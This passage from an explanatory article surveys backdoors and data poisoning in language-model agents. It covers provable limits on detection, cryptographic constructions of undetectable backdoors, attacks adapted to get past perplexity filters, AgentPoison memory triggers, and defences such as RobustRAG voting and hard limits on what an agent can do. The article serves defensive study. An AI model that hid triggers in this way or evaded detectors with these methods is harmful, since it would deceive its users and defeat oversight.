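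A defender who assumes nothing about the attack can't do well. Pichler and colleagues prove that if the number of possible training examples is infinite, then for every detector there is some attack against which it does no better than guessing. This holds even if the detector has the whole training set and knows the clean distribution exactly. If the number is finite, the detector needs a very large training set. For example, if the examples were five-token strings from a vocabulary of 30,000, their formula gives a requirement of about 60 billion training examples to keep the average error below 10% against every attack whose poisoned examples lie at least 0.9 from the clean ones. Detectors can still work well on particular attacks, as Pichler and colleagues acknowledge, but each relies on some assumption about how attackers behave.

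### Matching one score is easier than matching everything

If triggered queries have the same perplexities as benign ones, no filter that uses only perplexity can tell them apart, because the distance between the two sets of scores is 0. The texts themselves may still be far apart. In the perplexity-matched test by Alshaalan and Rodrigues, for example, the entropy detector's detection rate on LLaMA-2-7B was about 62 percentage points above its false-alarm rate, so the distance between the attacks and the benign prompts was at least about 0.62.

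Nobody can calculate the distance for real queries, since that would require the probability of every possible text. A working detector gives a lower bound, as in this case, but the distance could still be large when a detector fails. Codex, for example, called every triggered robot instruction clean, but another detector might have told them apart from clean instructions.

The limit also applies only to detectors that see just the query. If the shop checks the customer's account history too, the relevant distance is between pairs of request and history, which is at least as large as the distance between requests alone. For example, a fluently worded request would still look unusual if it came from a new account with nine refunds.

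### Backdoors that nobody can find without a key

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that a backdoor can be impossible to find with any realistic amount of computation, even for a defender who can study the model. In their example, a bank hires an outside firm to train a loan classifier. The firm keeps a secret key that lets it change a few details of any application so that the classifier approves it.

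A backdoor is called undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the backdoored model from an honestly trained one. This definition compares models, so it doesn't require a triggered input to resemble a clean one.

One of their constructions uses digital signatures. Only the holder of a secret key can feasibly produce a valid signature for a message, but anyone with the matching public key can check it. The firm builds a signature checker into the classifier. The checker treats most of the application as the message and some minor digits, such as the last digits of the loan amount, as the signature. If the signature is valid, the classifier changes its decision.

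The bank can query this classifier as often as it likes without finding an application on which it differs from the original. The proof works for any model and needs only the standard assumption that one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse, exist. But the construction doesn't hide the checker from someone who can read the model's code. A bank that found the checker could use it as a perfect detector, because the checker contains the public key.

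Goldwasser and colleagues also built backdoors that stay hidden from someone who has the complete model and its training data. They did this for only two simple kinds of network, each with one hidden layer of random weights. The firm trains the network as agreed but tampers with the random numbers that set those weights. Distinguishing the tampered numbers from genuine random ones would require solving problems that cryptographers believe are infeasible, such as certain lattice problems. But anyone who compares one triggered input with its original can work out the attacker's key and trigger the backdoor on any other input.

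#### Language models

Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues (2024), in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, extended the result to neural networks in general and to language models. They assume that the developer obfuscates every model before release, turning it into a program that behaves the same but that nobody can understand by reading it. Their proof needs a strong form of obfuscation called indistinguishability obfuscation, which means that if two programs of similar size always give the same outputs, nobody can tell which of them an obfuscated program came from.

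The backdoored model contains a long number and switches to the attacker's behaviour if the prompt contains a hidden seed that a known generator expands into that number. If the number were truly random, almost certainly no seed would produce it. Without such a seed, the backdoor could never activate, so the model would behave exactly like the honest model, and obfuscation would make the two indistinguishable. Nobody can tell the generator's output from a truly random number either, so nobody can tell whether a working seed exists.

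In a language model, the seed must be hidden in ordinary text. Kalavasis and colleagues assume, but don't build, a function that hides a string of bits in a prompt and another that reads it back. Their definition doesn't require the altered prompt to read naturally. In their illustration, each bit is encoded by spelling a word correctly or with a typo. A 128-bit seed, a common length for secret keys, would then need 128 words, about 64 of them misspelled. The proof would still hold, but a perplexity filter or an employee would notice the prompt at once. They call their constructions purely theoretical and suggest that a second language model could correct the typos.

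#### How far this is from triggers found by search

These proofs concern a dishonest developer who builds the secret into the model. AgentPoison doesn't change the model and has no secret key. It searches for a phrase that exploits an ordinary encoder, and a defender with the same encoder can run the same search. The cryptographic results don't imply that its triggers are undetectable, in the query or in the memory. They do rule out a scanner that can certify any model from an untrusted developer as clean.

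A backdoor is harder to hide when the attacker can only poison the training data. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attacks in which the model can learn the trigger rule only from the labels of its training examples. If training on those examples teaches the model the rule, a defender with equally many labelled examples can run the same training and learn it too. If no efficient method can learn the rule from examples, the attacker's training can't teach it to the model.

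Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attack's success and the defender's ability to reconstruct the rule rose together when the secret was a single position in the input. Both stayed at chance when the secret was based on a hard cryptographic problem.

The result requires the defender to have labelled examples of the trigger, which Kaneko expects to come from deliberate testing or from investigations after an attack. If the attacker used 90 poisoned examples, as in one of the MetaBackdoor tests, the shop would need about 90 identified triggered requests, as well as ordinary ones. If the fraud succeeded ten times a day, it would take nine days to produce that many triggered requests. The result also does not cover attackers who edit the model's weights directly or optimise the poisoned texts against a secret.

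### Testing a detector fairly

A detection rate measured on old attacks applies to attacks from the same distribution. A deployed detector flags a fixed set of texts, and an attacker needs only one effective trigger outside that set. A fair test therefore includes adaptive attacks designed to pass the detector. In 2025, Boreiko and colleagues found that attacks adapted to a perplexity limit kept most of their success.

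An attack adapted to one defence may not test another. The benchmark that Alshaalan and Rodrigues used includes some suffixes optimised to get past Llama Guard and others optimised for low perplexity, so it is a hard test for Llama Guard and perplexity filters. An attacker who wanted to avoid the entropy detector would instead penalise long runs of high-entropy tokens.

The choice of benign texts matters as much as the choice of attacks. If all the attacks in a test are long and all the benign texts are short, a detector that only counts words will look excellent. Matching the benign texts to the attacks on the property that the detector measures shows whether the detector can detect anything else about the attacks. But real customers' requests are not matched in this way, so the false-alarm rate from such a test is not the rate the shop would see. To measure that rate, the shop also needs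 to test the detector on an unselected sample of its own requests.

Pichler and colleagues observe that almost all evaluations of backdoor defences use only backdoored models and report no false-alarm rate for clean ones. Most models are probably clean, so these evaluations leave out most of the mistakes a defence would make in practice.

### Answering from each text separately

A defence can limit the damage a poisoned text does without identifying it. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduces RobustRAG, which has the language model answer from each retrieved text separately and then combines the answers. However natural a poisoned text reads, it can corrupt only the answer drawn from it.

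When the agent chooses from a fixed set of answers, the answers from the retrieved cases are combined by vote. Suppose the refund agent retrieves ten past cases and one is fake. If six of the nine genuine cases lead it to refuse and three lead it to refund, the fake one can raise the refund votes only to four, and the agent still refuses. If the genuine cases split five to four, the fake case can create a tie, so the result is not guaranteed. In general, the result is safe against $k'$ fake cases if the winner leads by more than $k'$ votes among the genuine cases that remain.

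Free-text answers need another method because the same answer can be worded differently, as in "Everest" and "Mount Everest is the highest". One version of RobustRAG counts how many of the separate answers contain each keyword, then has the model write a final answer from only the common keywords. One poisoned text can raise a keyword's count by at most one. Another version adds up the probabilities that the separate runs give to each next token, and one text can raise a token's total by at most 1.

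These caps allow Xiang and colleagues to calculate a certified accuracy, the share of questions that the system answers correctly whatever the attacker writes. With one poisoned text among ten, it was 69% to 71% for multiple-choice questions and 26% to 38% for short-answer questions on two open language models. Certified accuracy is a minimum, and the system did better against real attacks. On one set of short-answer questions, the keyword version with the Mistral model had a certified accuracy of 38% but answered 72% correctly under a prompt-injection attack, compared with 5% for ordinary RAG. Without an attack, the defence usually reduced accuracy only a little on question answering, but more on longer texts. Xiang and colleagues used only 100 questions from each question-answering collection, so each percentage could easily be off by several points.

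The guarantee disappears when poisoned texts match or outnumber the useful ones. Certified accuracy was zero when five of the ten texts were poisoned. For some questions, only one or two retrieved texts contain the answer, so one or two poisoned texts are enough to remove the guarantee. The vote, like A-MemGuard's consensus check, fails when the agent retrieves only one case or when every retrieved case is poisoned, as in most of AgentPoison's driving tests.

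Answering from each text separately also works poorly when the answer depends on combining several texts. If one record gives the delivery date and another gives the return period for that product, neither is enough on its own to decide whether a refund is due. Xiang and colleagues suggest splitting such questions into simpler ones, but they didn't test this. RobustRAG took 1.16 to 3.65 times as long as ordinary RAG on question answering.

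Goldwasser and colleagues analysed a related defence for classifiers with numerical inputs. It adds random noise to several copies of the input and averages the results, so a small change to the input can't change the decision much. This protects against any backdoor, even an undetectable one, whose trigger is much smaller than the noise. An attacker who knows the noise level can use a larger trigger, and adding more noise to counter this makes the classifier less accurate. Noise this small can't be added to text. Rewording is the nearest equivalent, and it had mixed results against AgentPoison.

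### Limiting what the agent can do

The shop can also restrict the agent with ordinary software outside the language model. The software could allow refunds only to the original payment card, only after the courier has scanned the returned parcel, and only up to $50 without approval from staff. A trigger may still cause the model to request a refund for a customer who keeps the goods, but the payment system will block it. This works equally well against gibberish, fluent triggers and cryptographic backdoors, because the rules don't depend on the wording of the request or on the model's judgement.

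Such rules fail when the agent must be free to take the harmful action. If the shop dropped the courier rule for cheap goods, ten triggered requests a day could still cost it $500. Staff approval helps only if staff check the order records, because the agent may give a plausible reason for the refund. A rule can also be too strict for honest customers, such as one whose faulty heater is unsafe to post.

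The three agents in the AgentPoison tests show that whether restricting an agent's actions can stop an attack depends on the agent's task. An agent that only answers questions about hospital records can use a database account without permission to delete anything, which would stop the attack that deletes patient data. No comparable restriction stops a question-answering agent from giving a wrong answer. A driving agent has to be able to brake suddenly, so a rule against sudden stops would be dangerous.
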